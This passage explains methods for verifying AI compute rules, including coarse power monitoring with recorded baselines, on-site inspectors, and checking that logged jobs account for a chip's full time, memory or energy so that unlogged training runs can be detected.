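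Coarse monitoring would also reveal less. A model should produce nearly the same power trace whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. Power readings would therefore be useless for enforcing a rule about cyberattacks, but inspectors could record a baseline while the model works on harmless data. They would not need to see the sensitive requests later unless the readings changed. Inspectors would still see the code, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site with limited contact with home until the secrets they had seen were out of date.

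When rerunning jobs, the verifier can sample only those that the operator logged. Even if 300 sampled jobs match perfectly, the operator may have left a training run out of the log. To detect such a run, the verifier has to check whether the logged jobs account for nearly all the chips' time, memory or energy, which requires physical measurements. For a ban on large training runs, coarse monitoring is the more practical place to start. For rules about data or the use of a model, the verifier needs to rerun workloads and use physical measurements to look for work missing from the log.
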